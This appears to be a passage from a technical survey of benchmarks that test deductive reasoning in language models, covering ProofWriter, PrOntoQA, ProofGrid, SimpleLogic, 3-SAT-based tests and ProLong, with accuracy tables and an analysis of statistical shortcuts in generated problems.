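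The step-by-step version is inefficient because it derives everything that follows from the theory to answer one question. Some test theories have 21 conclusions. Each conclusion also lengthens the input, which T5 limits to 512 tokens by default. For a theory with thousands of rules, the method would need a way to choose which conclusions to pursue.

### "Unknown" as an answer

Tafjord and colleagues also made a version of the data without the closed-world assumption. In this open-world version, a statement is true if the theory proves it, false if the theory proves its negation, and unknown otherwise. If the theory contains only the fact "Erin is young", then "Erin is rich" and "Erin is not rich" are both unknown. Adding the rule "Young people are not rich" makes "Erin is rich" false and "Erin is not rich" true.

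Negation also works differently, so the rule "If someone is not rich then they are careful" now applies to Erin only if the statement that she is not rich is in the theory or can be proved from it.

This removes one way of getting the right answer by accident. A model that stops reasoning early can no longer default to "false", because "false" now needs a proof just as "true" does. Random guessing among the three answers succeeds only a third of the time.

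Answer accuracy still overstated how well the models could reason. The whole-proof model trained to depth 3 got 93.7% of the open-world answers right at depth 5, but only 35.1% of the proofs. The step-by-step version got 98.8% of the answers and 86.4% of the proofs right.

Tafjord and colleagues trained another model to list every fact that would, on its own, make an unknown statement provable. In the example above, without the added rule, the fact "Erin is not rich" would make "Erin is careful" provable. On theories from the deepest dataset, the model's list was exactly right 93.5% of the time.

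### Invented categories in PrOntoQA

The step-by-step version of ProofWriter draws every available conclusion, whereas a model that writes out a single line of reasoning has to choose among them. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduced PrOntoQA, a test that checks such a line of reasoning one sentence at a time.

Each PrOntoQA problem describes a chain of 3 to 10 categories, in which every member of one category also belongs to the next. Most categories have invented names, as in "Every impus is a dumpus", so a model can't use facts about real animals to answer. Categories can have properties, such as being small or not being hot. The model is given an individual's category and must decide whether that individual has a certain property. Every proof uses only one kind of step, such as concluding that Alex is a dumpus because Alex is an impus and every impus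 is a dumpus.

In an early version, the property in the question appeared in exactly one rule, so a model could find "Every ... is a vertebrate" and answer "true" without checking whether the rule applied. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 further trained to follow instructions, answered almost all of these problems correctly. Saparov and He therefore added a rule giving the opposite property to an unrelated category, such as "Every insect is not a vertebrate".

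The sentences are simple enough that a program can translate the model's written reasoning back into logic. The program then checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones and whether it belongs to the proof of the answer. A step that is logically valid but leads away from the goal counts as misleading.

### A valid step in the wrong direction

One of Saparov and He's problems asks whether Alex is hot. Alex is a zumpus, and the rules lead from zumpus to tumpus, wumpus, impus and dumpus. InstructGPT correctly followed the chain as far as "Alex is a dumpus". At that point two rules applied:

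- Every dumpus is not hot.
- Dumpuses are vumpuses.

The first rule is enough to show that the answer is "false". InstructGPT used the second and concluded that Alex is a vumpus, which is true but doesn't help answer the question. It continued to numpus, the last category in the chain, where there were no more rules to apply. It then made up a rule that numpuses are jompuses, which led it back to zumpus. Its last step was "Alex is feisty", a true statement about a property that wasn't in the question, and it answered "true".

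This failure was typical. On five-step problems with invented categories, 93.2% of InstructGPT's steps followed strictly from what came before, and 5.9% were invalid. In the proofs that failed, the first departure from the correct proof was far more often a misleading step than an invalid one. InstructGPT sometimes returned to the correct proof, but this became less likely the longer it had been away from it. Across 46 logical tasks, *Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2023) similarly found that models were fairly good at single steps but poor at chaining them.

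InstructGPT also did better on long chains when the rules appeared in the same order as in the proof. Its accuracy on five-step problems fell to about chance when the order was reversed. When the problems used real categories and true statements about them, accuracy did not fall between three and five steps, apparently because the model could skip steps using facts from its training.

Saparov and He tried two remedies on the hardest setting, where 54.5% of proofs were correct. In the first, the model wrote 40 chains of reasoning for each problem and a program picked the most probable one. In the second, the worked examples in the prompt showed a search that took wrong turns and recovered from them. The first scored 56% and the second 55%, so neither was a real improvement. In the cases they inspected, the model had given a higher probability to the wrong proof than to the right one, so picking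 the most probable chain could not help.

At each category, InstructGPT only had to choose between moving to the next category and stating a property, and it failed at this choice. A mathematical proof usually offers many more options. However, the models tested date from 2022, and only the largest did better than chance. A newer study rates RuleTaker, ProofWriter and PrOntoQA as highly saturated, meaning that current models score too well for the tests to tell them apart.

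### ProofGrid: harder proofs in a small language

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) presents ProofGrid, a suite of 15 tasks in which models write proofs, find errors in them or fill in missing parts. Most of the tasks use propositional logic, where letters stand for whole statements. Models write their proofs in a small formal language that the prompt describes in full, and a program checks each line.

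ProofGrid requires kinds of reasoning that forward chaining doesn't cover. In one problem, the premises are "if A then B", "if not A then C" and "if C then D", and the goal is to prove "B or D". Forward chaining can't start, because no premise states any letter as a fact. The proof has to consider two cases. If A holds, B follows. If A doesn't hold, C follows, and then D. Either way, "B or D" is true.

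Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested 24 models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The basic writing task has 400 problems that need fairly short proofs. For 90% of the problems, the shortest correct proof any model found had at most 36 lines. The basic checking task has 300 proofs, half of them correct, and the model has to find the first error in each proof, if there is one, and identify its type. In the masking task, a program hides between 30% and 90% of the formulas and rule names in a correct proof, and the model has to restore a working proof.

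| Model | Writing, strict | Writing, tolerant | Checking, with error | Checking, yes or no | Masking, tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 99 | 94 | 97 | 98 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93 | 99 | 92 | 94 | 89 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 98 | 92 | 95 | 90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60 | 94 | 90 | 94 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 21 | 60 | 73 | 82 | 54 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 15 | 23 | 51 | 5 |

(Percentages correct.)

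The two writing scores come from the same proofs. The strict checker rejects any departure from the language's rules. The tolerant checker repairs missing brackets and forgives small slips, such as taking the left half of "A and B" when the model clearly meant the right half, but it still rejects conclusions that don't follow. The tolerant score was 19 points higher on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 34 points, often because it had found a sound argument but made mistakes when copying it out.

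Which score is fairer depends on what the test is for. A competent mathematician could misplace a bracket in an unfamiliar notation, which is a reason to use the more lenient score. However, the prompt defines every rule and gives examples, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou point out that following stated rules is part of what the test measures. The strict score is more relevant to a user who wants a proof that a computer will accept.

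The checking results again show how much a yes-or-no question can overstate a model's ability. GPT-4o scored 51%, about chance, when it only had to say whether a proof was correct, and 23% when it also had to identify the error. For the strongest models the difference was only two or three points, so most of their correct verdicts came with a correct diagnosis.

### Accuracy on longer proofs

Proof length had little effect on scores in the basic checking task, where most proofs had fewer than 50 lines. The ten strongest models' scores fell slightly as proofs got longer, and the best of them stayed above 80% throughout. The other 14 models' scores fell more, but still modestly.

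Masking separated the models much more sharply. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy barely changed, and the other three models in the top four declined only a little. Most of the bottom 14 fell to about zero on proofs of 30 to 35 steps.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou attribute the difference to compounding errors. A model gets credit only if it fills in every blank correctly. If it gets each blank right with probability *q*, independently of the others, its chance of completing a proof with *M* blanks is *q* to the power *M*. A model that is 99% accurate per blank completes about 55% of proofs with 60 blanks, and one that is 90% accurate completes about 12% of proofs with 20 blanks. A constant error rate per blank can therefore make the completion rate fall steeply with length, even if there is no particular length at which the model stops being able to reason.

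Even the strongest models did poorly at checking much longer proofs. Arkoudas and Batzoglou gave four models 50 proofs to check, each 720 to 987 lines long. Nine of the proofs contained a single error. On the full task, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 65%, GPT-5.2 64%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 48% and GPT-5.4 44%. With only 50 proofs, each figure is uncertain by about 13 points. When asked only whether each proof was correct, the best model scored 69%, less than the 82% it would have scored by answering "correct" every time. GPT-5.4 scored 48% on this version, so it must have rejected at least 17 of the 41 correct proofs.

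The same arithmetic may account for much of this. A model that wrongly objects to one correct line in a thousand would accept a correct 30-line proof 97% of the time, but a correct 839-line proof, the average length here, only 43% of the time. Besides being long, these proofs contain about 215 subproofs each, often nested five or six deep, so the model has to keep track of which assumptions apply at each line.

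### Whether the proof produced the answer

A model that writes a valid proof may still have reached its answer another way. The whole-proof version of ProofWriter writes its answer before the proof, so it can't have derived the answer from the written proof. It might have worked through the same steps internally, or it might have recognized the answer some other way and then constructed a proof to fit.

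The step-by-step version is much better in this respect, because the program takes the answer from the chain of conclusions. A smaller version of the problem remains inside each step, because the model writes the new conclusion before naming the sentences that support it and may not have used them. Researchers could test this by deleting a cited sentence and checking whether the model still draws the conclusion, as Clark and colleagues did with RuleTaker's answers.

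In PrOntoQA the reasoning comes before the answer and so could affect it. Saparov and He found across 48 experiments that settings with more valid proofs also had more correct answers, and concluded that answer accuracy was a reasonable measure of reasoning on their test. The correlation is consistent with the model using its written reasoning but doesn't prove it, because harder problems could lower both scores even if neither depended on the other. A more direct test would be to change a written step and see whether the answer changes. Newer reasoning models also produce right answers with faulty reasoning, as the later section on ProLong describes.

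ProofGrid's writing tasks mostly avoid this problem, because the model is told what to prove and the proof is the whole answer. But a correct proof from a model is weaker evidence of a settled grasp of the rules than one from a person. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often wrote a correct proof and then rejected it when asked to check it. The models also judged the same inference differently in different proofs. Under one rule of the proof language, if "P or Q" is true and one of the two is ruled out, the other must be true. GPT-5.2 rejected the use of "not B" to rule out "not not B" in one proof, but in another it accepted the use of C to rule out "not C", which is the same inference.

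## SimpleLogic: the same rules under different sampling

The models that scored above 99% on RuleTaker were tested on questions from the same generator that produced their training data. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a similar model on one generator's problems and tested it on another's. Both generators used the same logic, wording and size limits, so a model that had learned to apply rules should have done about equally well on both. On the deepest problems, its accuracy fell from 95.5% with the first generator to 57.3% with the second.

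### The problem space

SimpleLogic, Zhang and colleagues' set of possible problems, is narrower than RuleTaker in most respects. Every problem is about one person, Alice, and there is no negation. The program picks 5 to 30 properties, or predicates, from a list of 150 adjectives. At least one is a stated fact about Alice. Each rule has one to three conditions and one conclusion, and there can be up to four times as many rules as properties. The largest theories therefore have 120 rules, compared with nine in RuleTaker. The model has to decide whether one more statement about Alice is true, under RuleTaker's closed-world assumption. Proof depth runs from 0 to 6.

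One published example has ten properties, 36 rules and the single fact that Alice is frail. The question is whether she is disgusted. Forward chaining derives that she is helpless and broad-minded, then impatient, then long, and then stops. Three rules lead to "disgusted", but they require Alice to be fancy, blushing or frantic. Every rule that leads to one of those properties requires another of them, or "gifted", or "disgusted" itself, and "gifted" requires "blushing" or "frantic". Deriving any of these five properties therefore requires another of the five, and Alice starts with none of them, so the answer is false.

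### A network that solves every problem

Zhang and colleagues showed that BERT, the model they used, has enough layers and parameters to solve SimpleLogic. They set the weights of a 12-layer BERT by hand so that it carries out forward chaining.

The first layer turns the text into a list of rules, storing three conditions and a conclusion for each. Every condition and conclusion has a code that identifies its property and a number that shows whether the property is known to hold. If a rule has fewer than three conditions, the layer fills the empty places with dummy conditions that always hold. A fact becomes a rule with only dummy conditions.

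Each later layer performs one round of forward chaining. First, attention lets every condition find conclusions about the same property elsewhere in the problem. If some rule has already established that Alice is helpless, every condition that says "helpless" receives a value of at least 0.8. A condition that nothing has established receives at most 0.2. The layer then adds the three values for each rule and computes

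10 × [ReLU(*s* − 2.3) − ReLU(*s* − 2.4)],

where *s* is the sum and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If all three conditions hold, *s* is at least 2.4 and the result is 1. If one is missing, *s* is at most 2.2 and the result is 0. The conclusion therefore becomes true exactly when all its conditions are, and the next layer can build on it.

Zhang and colleagues proved that a BERT with *n* layers can solve any SimpleLogic problem that needs up to *n* − 2 steps. Twelve layers are therefore enough for 10 steps, and SimpleLogic problems need at most 6. They also programmed a 12-layer BERT to do this, and it correctly answered every problem of up to 10 steps. So when a trained BERT of this size fails on SimpleLogic, the cause isn't a lack of capacity. The proof doesn't show whether training would ever find weights that solve these problems.

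### Rules first or answers first

Zhang and colleagues wrote two samplers that produce problems in a range of sizes. If every possible problem were equally likely, over 99.99% would have 30 properties and 120 rules, because there are vastly more ways to write a large theory than a small one.

Rule-Priority draws the rules first. It chooses how many properties, rules and facts to use, fills them in at random, picks a question and runs forward chaining to find the answer. Suppose it draws the facts that Alice is brave and calm, and these rules:

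- If angry, then dull.
- If brave, then eager.
- If brave and calm, then friendly.

Forward chaining adds that Alice is eager and friendly. If the question is whether she is dull, the answer is false, because nothing shows that she is angry.

Label-Priority chooses the answers first. It sorts the properties into levels and marks each one true or false at random. The true properties on the bottom level become the facts. Every true property on a higher level gets a rule whose conditions are true properties from the level below, and every false one gets a rule whose conditions are all false. For example, the program might put "angry", "brave" and "calm" on the bottom level and "dull", "eager" and "friendly" above them, then mark "angry" and "dull" false and the rest true. It could then write the same three rules. Finally, it adds random rules to obscure the structure, leaving out any that would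 prove a property marked false, such as "If eager, then dull".

As the example shows, both samplers can produce the same problem, but with different frequencies. Zhang and colleagues describe both as covering the whole problem space, which seems slightly too strong for Label-Priority. Its pseudocode allows at most half as many levels as properties, so it could never produce a bare chain of four rules through five properties. Rule-Priority has no such gap, so a model trained on it can't be failing because the sampler leaves out some kinds of problem.

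### Accuracy on the other sampler's problems

Zhang and colleagues drew 80,000 problems at each depth from each sampler, 560,000 per sampler in total, and fine-tuned one BERT on each set.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
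| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |

(Percentages correct at each depth.)

The model trained on Rule-Priority problems did well on Label-Priority problems up to depth 2, then got steadily worse as depth increased. The model trained on Label-Priority problems got only two-thirds of the depth-1 Rule-Priority problems right, though these need a single rule application. Its accuracy was lowest at depth 2 and rose at greater depths. A model that could chain only a few steps would do worst on the deepest problems, so this one was probably relying on something other than chaining.

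Training on problems from both samplers seemed to fix this, and the model reached 95.6% accuracy at depth 6 on a test set of the same mixture. Zhang and colleagues then altered Label-Priority slightly so that statements tended to have more alternative proofs. On these problems, the same model scored 98.1% at depth 0, 80.3% at depth 3 and 55.2% at depth 6. The researchers found no sign that adding more kinds of training data would eventually produce a model that reasons.

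"On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data" concludes that BERT had not learned to reason, since the correct procedure is the same for every sampler. That conclusion is fair for the deep problems. At shallow depths, the results from Rule-Priority training could also mean that the model learned to chain two or three steps reliably and guessed when a problem needed more.

### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

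In a theory without negation, an extra rule, like an extra fact, can only add conclusions, because every earlier proof still works. Suppose a program fixes the facts and the question and then draws random rules one at a time. With each new rule, the chance that the statement in question has a proof can only stay the same or rise:

P(true | *r* + 1 rules) ≥ P(true | *r* rules).

In the Rule-Priority data, the answer is "true" for 49.9% of the problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80 rules. A model could therefore get more than nine out of ten of the 80-rule problems right by counting the rules and ignoring their content.

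Zhang and colleagues call the number of rules and the number of facts statistical features, meaning countable properties of a problem that correlate with the answer. A less obvious one is the average number of properties per sentence, which they call the branching factor. In the example about Alice, the two facts mention one property each and the three rules mention two, two and three, so the average is 1.8. When the average is higher, the answer is less often true, because a rule with three conditions is harder to satisfy than a rule with one. Features can also be combined, and Zhang and colleagues argue that some are probably too complicated for a person to think of.

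The inequality assumes that the program draws the rules without regard to the answer. Label-Priority violates this assumption, but Zhang and colleagues found that "true" still becomes more common with more rules, as it does under uniform sampling. The exact relationship differs between samplers, so a model that has learned how many rules make "true" the better guess in one set of problems will misjudge problems from another.

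This shortcut would help little on RuleTaker, which has equal numbers of true and false questions about each theory. SimpleLogic has only one question per theory, so a property of the whole theory can predict the answer. *RobustLR* (2022), whose generator is based on Label-Priority, likewise uses negated statements to control the proportions of true and false answers within each theory. Even after such balancing, a feature that depends on the question can still predict the answer, such as how often the property it asks about appears in the theory.

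### Balancing the number of rules

To find out whether BERT actually used the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues made a version of the Rule-Priority data in which that number didn't help predict the answer. They discarded problems until half the answers were "true" for each number of rules. Discarding as few as possible would have left only 339 of the 2,322 problems with 80 rules, but 6,822 of the 6,860 with 38 rules, so problems with many rules would have become rare. To keep the original mix of sizes, they generated ten times as many problems as they needed, about 5.6 million, which took 20 hours on a 40-core computer. They balanced only the problems with up to 80 rules, which make up 90% of the data. Balancing those with up to 110 rules would have required generating about 56 million problems, which would have taken 200 hours.

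At depth 6, the two versions of the training data gave these results:

| Trained on | Original Rule-Priority test | Balanced test | Label-Priority test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Rule-Priority | 95.5 | 88.3 | 57.3 |
| Balanced Rule-Priority | 97.0 | 94.4 | 68.1 |

The first model lost 7.2 points when the number of rules stopped being informative. Zhang and colleagues say that only the model's use of this feature can explain the loss. But the second model, which had no reason to learn the feature for most theories, also scored 2.6 points lower on the balanced test than on the original. The balanced problems are probably a little harder in themselves, so the first model's use of the number of rules may explain most of its loss but not all of it.

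The rise from 57.3% to 68.1% on Label-Priority problems is the more important result, because it shows that removing a feature from the training data made the model better at problems sampled in a different way. The gain closed about a quarter of the gap to the 99.0% that a model trained on Label-Priority problems achieved. The rest of the gap may come from other features, from a limit on how many steps the model had learned to chain, or from both.

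The number of problems a program must generate grows quickly when it removes several features at once by discarding problems. If a share *p* of a group of problems is true and *p* is above one half, balancing the group means keeping all the false problems and an equal number of true ones. This leaves 2(1 − *p*) of the group, so the program has to generate at least 1/[2(1 − *p*)] times as many problems as it will use.

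| Rule-Priority problems with | Share true | Problems to generate per problem kept |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 |
| 15 facts and a branching factor of 2.65 to 2.75 | 97.5% | 20.0 |
| 15 facts, the same branching factor and 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 |

Each added feature makes the answer more predictable and roughly triples the work needed to remove the features together. These figures are minimums, since they cover one combination of feature values and others may predict the answer more strongly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all such features jointly is infeasible.

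### Building near-identical pairs

That estimate applies to generating random problems and discarding most of them. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, kept Zhang and colleagues' samplers but edited problems instead of discarding most of them. They turned a true problem into a false one by removing rules or facts until the proof failed, then adding others to keep the problem about as complex. To turn a false problem into a true one, they added a rule that completed a proof and removed another rule with the same conclusion. Each edited problem looks almost the same as its original but has the opposite answer.

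In the original Rule-Priority data, the correlation between the number of rules and the answer was 0.277. In the edited problems it was −0.247, and in the two sets together it was 0.019. The correlation between how often the queried property appears and the answer fell from 0.431 to 0.078. Vompa and Tammet acknowledge that their method is difficult to implement and doesn't fully remove more complicated features.

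They also noticed that forward chaining tends to finish early on false problems, even when the problems are balanced by the usual depth measure for false statements, which is how far an attempted proof gets before it fails. A model could therefore use the length of forward chaining as a clue to the answer. Vompa and Tammet balanced false problems by the number of rounds that forward chaining takes to finish.

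Removing the clues did not by itself teach a model to reason. Vompa and Tammet trained small eight-layer transformers on Rule-Priority problems and tested them on Label-Priority ones. Within the trained range of sizes and depths, adding the edited pairs made no measurable difference for models trained only to give the answer. It raised accuracy by 7.1 points on average for models also trained to write out the steps of forward chaining, even though these models answered the test questions without writing anything first. Training on written steps helped more, adding 18.9 points on average. Vompa and Tammet suggest that a model that depends entirely on shortcuts has nothing left to learn from once they are gone. Written steps presumably give it something else to learn.

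Vompa and Tammet also found that increasing the number of layers from 8 to 128 made direct answers as accurate as written reasoning on problems up to depth 6, the limit of the training data. Written reasoning remained better on deeper problems. Adding layers also made it easier for a probe to read from the activations which intermediate conclusions were provable. One would expect this if the models were doing something like the forward chaining in the hand-built BERT, although a probe can't show that they used the information.

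These results weaken the more pessimistic reading of the 2022 paper. A transformer that answers in one pass can learn to handle problems from another sampler, given suitable data, enough layers and examples of the reasoning steps. However, the setting is artificial. The models were tiny by current standards, and their input marked whether each word was part of a fact, a condition or a conclusion, which left little language to parse.

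### Where the hard problems are

Another weakness of random sampling is that most random problems are easy, so a model can do well on them without being able to solve the hard ones. A few months before SimpleLogic appeared, Richardson and Sabharwal addressed this by drawing hard problems from satisfiability, the question of whether a set of statements can all be true together. Questions about proof are a special case, because a theory proves that Alice is dull exactly when the theory and "Alice is not dull" can't all be true together.

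In 3-SAT, the standard version of the problem, each statement is a clause that lists three possibilities, at least one of which must hold. Richardson and Sabharwal wrote many of their clauses as rules about recipes. For example, "If carrot and not steak then apples" means that the recipe has no carrot, or has steak, or has apples. The ingredients are the variables, and a solution is a choice of ingredients that satisfies every clause.

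Most random 3-SAT problems are easy to guess. With *n* variables there are 2^*n* ways to set them true or false, and each random clause rules out one-eighth of these, so *m* clauses leave an average of 2^*n* × (7/8)^*m* solutions. With 20 variables and 40 clauses, the average is about 5,000, and nearly every problem has a solution. With 160 clauses, it is about 0.0006, and almost none does. A model could get both kinds right by comparing the number of clauses with the number of variables, much as BERT could get SimpleLogic problems right by counting rules.

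The ratio of clauses to variables is a poor predictor of the answer only in a narrow band between these extremes. For large 3-SAT problems, the chance of a solution drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 at about 4.27 clauses per variable. Conventional solvers are also slowest near this ratio, because they have to try many combinations before finding a solution or ruling one out. Richardson and Sabharwal took most of their problems from the band where the chance of a solution is between 40% and 60%.

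They used a conventional solver, Z3, to measure how hard the resulting problems were. For the median RuleTaker problem, Z3 never had to guess a value or back up from a wrong guess. For the median problem in their two new training sets, it had to back up four times in one set and six in the other. This helps explain why models trained on RuleTaker did so badly on their harder RuleTaker-style set.

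Hard problems also made better training data. Richardson and Sabharwal trained three copies of T5 on problems with ten variables and tested them on problems with five to ten. The copy trained on hard problems scored 86.4% on hard test problems and 92.4% on easy ones, compared with 78.7% and 89.7% for the copy trained on random problems. The third copy, trained only on easy problems, did slightly worse than the one trained on random problems.

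Even with good training data, the model did not learn a general method. A T5 trained on problems with 5 to 12 variables averaged 93.4% on new problems of those sizes, but it scored 80.7% on hard problems with 20 variables and 51.8%, about chance, on hard problems with 50.

The same approach works for sentences closer to ordinary English. Madusanka, Pratt-Hartmann and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Language Satisfiability*, located the hard band for sets of sentences such as "Every carpenter who admires some writer is an electrician". When sentences contain verbs as well as nouns, the band depends on both the ratio of sentences to nouns and the ratio of sentences to verbs.

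Hard-band sampling would not have solved the problem with SimpleLogic. Its theories contain only facts and rules with a single positive conclusion, so forward chaining solves them quickly and without guessing, however many rules there are. BERT failed on problems that are easy for any conventional solver. A test designer therefore has to check for both statistical features and a lack of hard cases, because fixing one does not fix the other.

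### Prompted models and reasoning models

Zhang and colleagues tested one small model, which was fine-tuned on half a million problems and answered in a single pass. The 2023 conference version of *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* adds that T5 behaved similarly. Its conclusion is also more cautious, suggesting that training on datasets might not be enough for a model to learn reasoning or planning.

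If randomly generated problems with many rules mostly have the answer "true", a high score on them is weak evidence of reasoning for any model. The explanation of BERT's errors is harder to apply to a model that receives only a few SimpleLogic problems in a prompt, because that model has had no chance to learn how the number of rules correlates with the answer in that generator. If it does badly, the cause is probably something else.

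A model may still have habits that happen to suit the test. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, gave 3-SAT problems to 12 prompted models and found that most answered "satisfiable" nearly every time. This looks like competence on problems with few clauses and complete failure on problems with many. They therefore paired unsatisfiable problems with satisfiable versions, made by changing or deleting one part, and gave credit only when a model got both right. Always answering "satisfiable" scores 50% on ordinary accuracy but zero on pairs, where random guessing scores 25%.

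With 25 or more variables, most models without built-in reasoning got fewer than 20% of the pairs right, while their ordinary accuracy stayed near 50%. GPT-5, a reasoning model from 2025, got 79% of the pairs right at 25 variables. At 50 variables it got 35%, but only about a fifth of its runs finished before the time limit, so this figure is a poor measure of its reasoning. The prompt included an instruction to give the final result "with no extra explanation", which may have made the other models less likely to write out their working.

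Written reasoning helps a lot on such problems. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) turned 3-SAT problems with up to ten variables into puzzles about ordering food for a group. Each person is satisfied if the order includes something they like or leaves out something they dislike. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well outside the hard band, but within it they found a correct order, or correctly said there was none, only about 10% of the time. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did better in the hard band than the others did outside it. In its written reasoning, it tries a choice, follows the consequences and goes back when the choice fails.

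The other four models were also prompted to think step by step, so the prompt alone was not enough. R1 had apparently learned in training to use its written reasoning to search for a solution. Writing out a search could also be enough for much newer models on problems of this size. In a case described in *BeyondBench* (2025), GPT-5 and o3 both solved a problem with 12 variables and 52 clauses (4.3 clauses per variable) by writing out a standard search procedure.

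Hazra and colleagues also tested R1 on Horn satisfiability, an easier class of problem that is more relevant to SimpleLogic because it includes theories made of facts and simple if-then rules. R1 was nearly perfect on it, so BERT's failure on the same kind of logic doesn't reflect a limit on language models in general. R1 probably didn't achieve this score by counting rules as BERT did, because it had not been fine-tuned on Hazra and colleagues' generator.

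A reasoning model can, however, pick up shortcuts during its own training, especially if that training uses generated problems with checkable answers. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) tracked models through this kind of training and found that they came to rely less on irrelevant features. In one group, its measure of that reliance fell from 39% to about 17% over 2,000 training steps.

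## ProLong: reasoning models on longer chains of rules

RuleTaker's proofs stop at depth 5 and SimpleLogic's at depth 6, and recent reasoning models solve most problems at those depths. Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim built ProLong, which has proofs up to depth 22, to find out how much further these models can go. They presented it in October 2026 in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*. A single ProLong theory can have thousands of rules, none of which contain negation.

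### Rules written in Prolog

ProLong's theories are in Prolog, a programming language for logic, because English sentences can be ambiguous and can lead a model to answer from what it knows about the world. Here is a theory with two rules and three facts:

```
p(X,Y) :- q(Y,X), s(X).
q(X,Y) :- r(X), t(Y).
s(o1).
r(o2).
t(o1).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", and the comma between two conditions means "and". Capital letters are variables that can stand for any object, while o1 and o2 are particular objects. A practical version of the top rule is that an employee may access a system if the system is approved for the employee and the employee has completed security training.

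The model has to decide whether a query, such as p(o1,o2), is provable. Prolog works backward from the query, a method called backward chaining. The top rule, with o1 as X and o2 as Y, requires q(o2,o1) and s(o1). The theory lists s(o1) as a fact. To prove q(o2,o1), Prolog uses the other rule, with o2 as X and o1 as Y, which requires r(o2) and t(o1). Both are facts, so the query is provable, with depth 2.

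The top rule swaps the order of the two objects. A model that missed the swap would look for q(o1,o2), which requires r(o1) and t(o2). It would find neither and wrongly conclude that the query is unprovable.

### One altered fact

The generator starts from a query that will be provable and writes a rule for it, usually with about two conditions. It then writes a rule for each condition in the same way. One condition in each rule always gets a chain of the full remaining depth, and the others get chains of random depth up to that limit. When a branch has no depth left, its last condition becomes a fact.

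Each relation is the conclusion of only one rule, and the rules never loop. A solver therefore only has to check every branch. It never has to choose between two rules, as InstructGPT had to on PrOntoQA, or backtrack from a dead end.

To make an unprovable query, the generator copies the facts, substitutes different objects, and changes one object in one of the copied facts. In the example, the copy for the query p(o3,o4) would contain s(o3), r(o4) and t(o3). If the generator changes t(o3) to t(o5), p(o3,o4) has no proof, although the theory still contains two of the three facts a proof would need. The generator shuffles both sets of facts and the rules into one theory and pairs it with each query in a separate problem.

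Because the two queries share a theory, the number of rules and other statistical features of the theory can't predict the answer. The facts may still offer a shortcut. The rules never introduce new objects, so a query about o3 and o4 depends only on facts about o3 and o4, and a program that compared the two sets of facts could probably spot the altered one without following any rules. However, the models weren't trained on ProLong, so they couldn't have learned the shortcut that way, and there is no sign in their scores that they discovered it.

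ProLong has 100 theories at each even depth from 0 to 22, which gives 2,400 problems. The theories grow quickly with depth:

| Depth | Rules | Facts | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 133 |
| 4 | 9 | 26 | 351 |
| 10 | 95 | 268 | 2,543 |
| 16 | 666 | 1,788 | 17,059 |
| 22 | 2,425 | 6,381 | 62,071 |

(Medians.)

From depth 10 to depth 22, the longest chain roughly doubles, but the number of rules grows 25-fold because most rules branch. A proof uses every rule and about half of the facts, so a model can't succeed by finding just a few relevant lines. At depth 22, it has to establish about 5,600 separate statements. SWI-Prolog, an ordinary Prolog interpreter, does this in about half a second.

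### Accuracy at greater depths

All eight models were close to perfect on the shallowest problems, so they could evidently read Prolog. Beyond depth 10, most approached 50%, the score for guessing. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate as GPT-5.5 through depth 12, but dropped sharply between depths 14 and 16 and was near chance at depth 22. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate until depth 16 and scored 67% at depth 20. With 200 problems at each depth, the margin of error on that score is six or seven points, so it is clearly above chance. Even the longest theories filled only a fraction of the models' context windows, which range from 256,000 to a million tokens.

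The other models were GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6, Qwen3.6-27B and two sizes of Qwen3.5. Their developers released all eight between late February and late April 2026. Stronger models have come out since, but they seem to have no published ProLong scores, so these results do not show what the best models can do now.

*Reasoning Models Lose their Way with Long Deduction*, an earlier version of the paper, reported in its abstract that all eight models tested fell to chance as depth increased. By October, GPT-5.5 was scoring above chance at depth 20. The earlier abstract does not name its models, so the difference could come from newer models or from changes to the test.

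### A growing bias towards "unprovable"

On ProLong, scores near 50% usually reflected a bias toward answering "unprovable" rather than guessing. Beyond depth 10, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 gave this answer increasingly often, and by depths 16 to 18 they gave it to the great majority of queries. GPT-5.5 had a milder form of the same bias. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable queries and correctly rejected 91 of the 100 unprovable ones, for an accuracy of about 47%.

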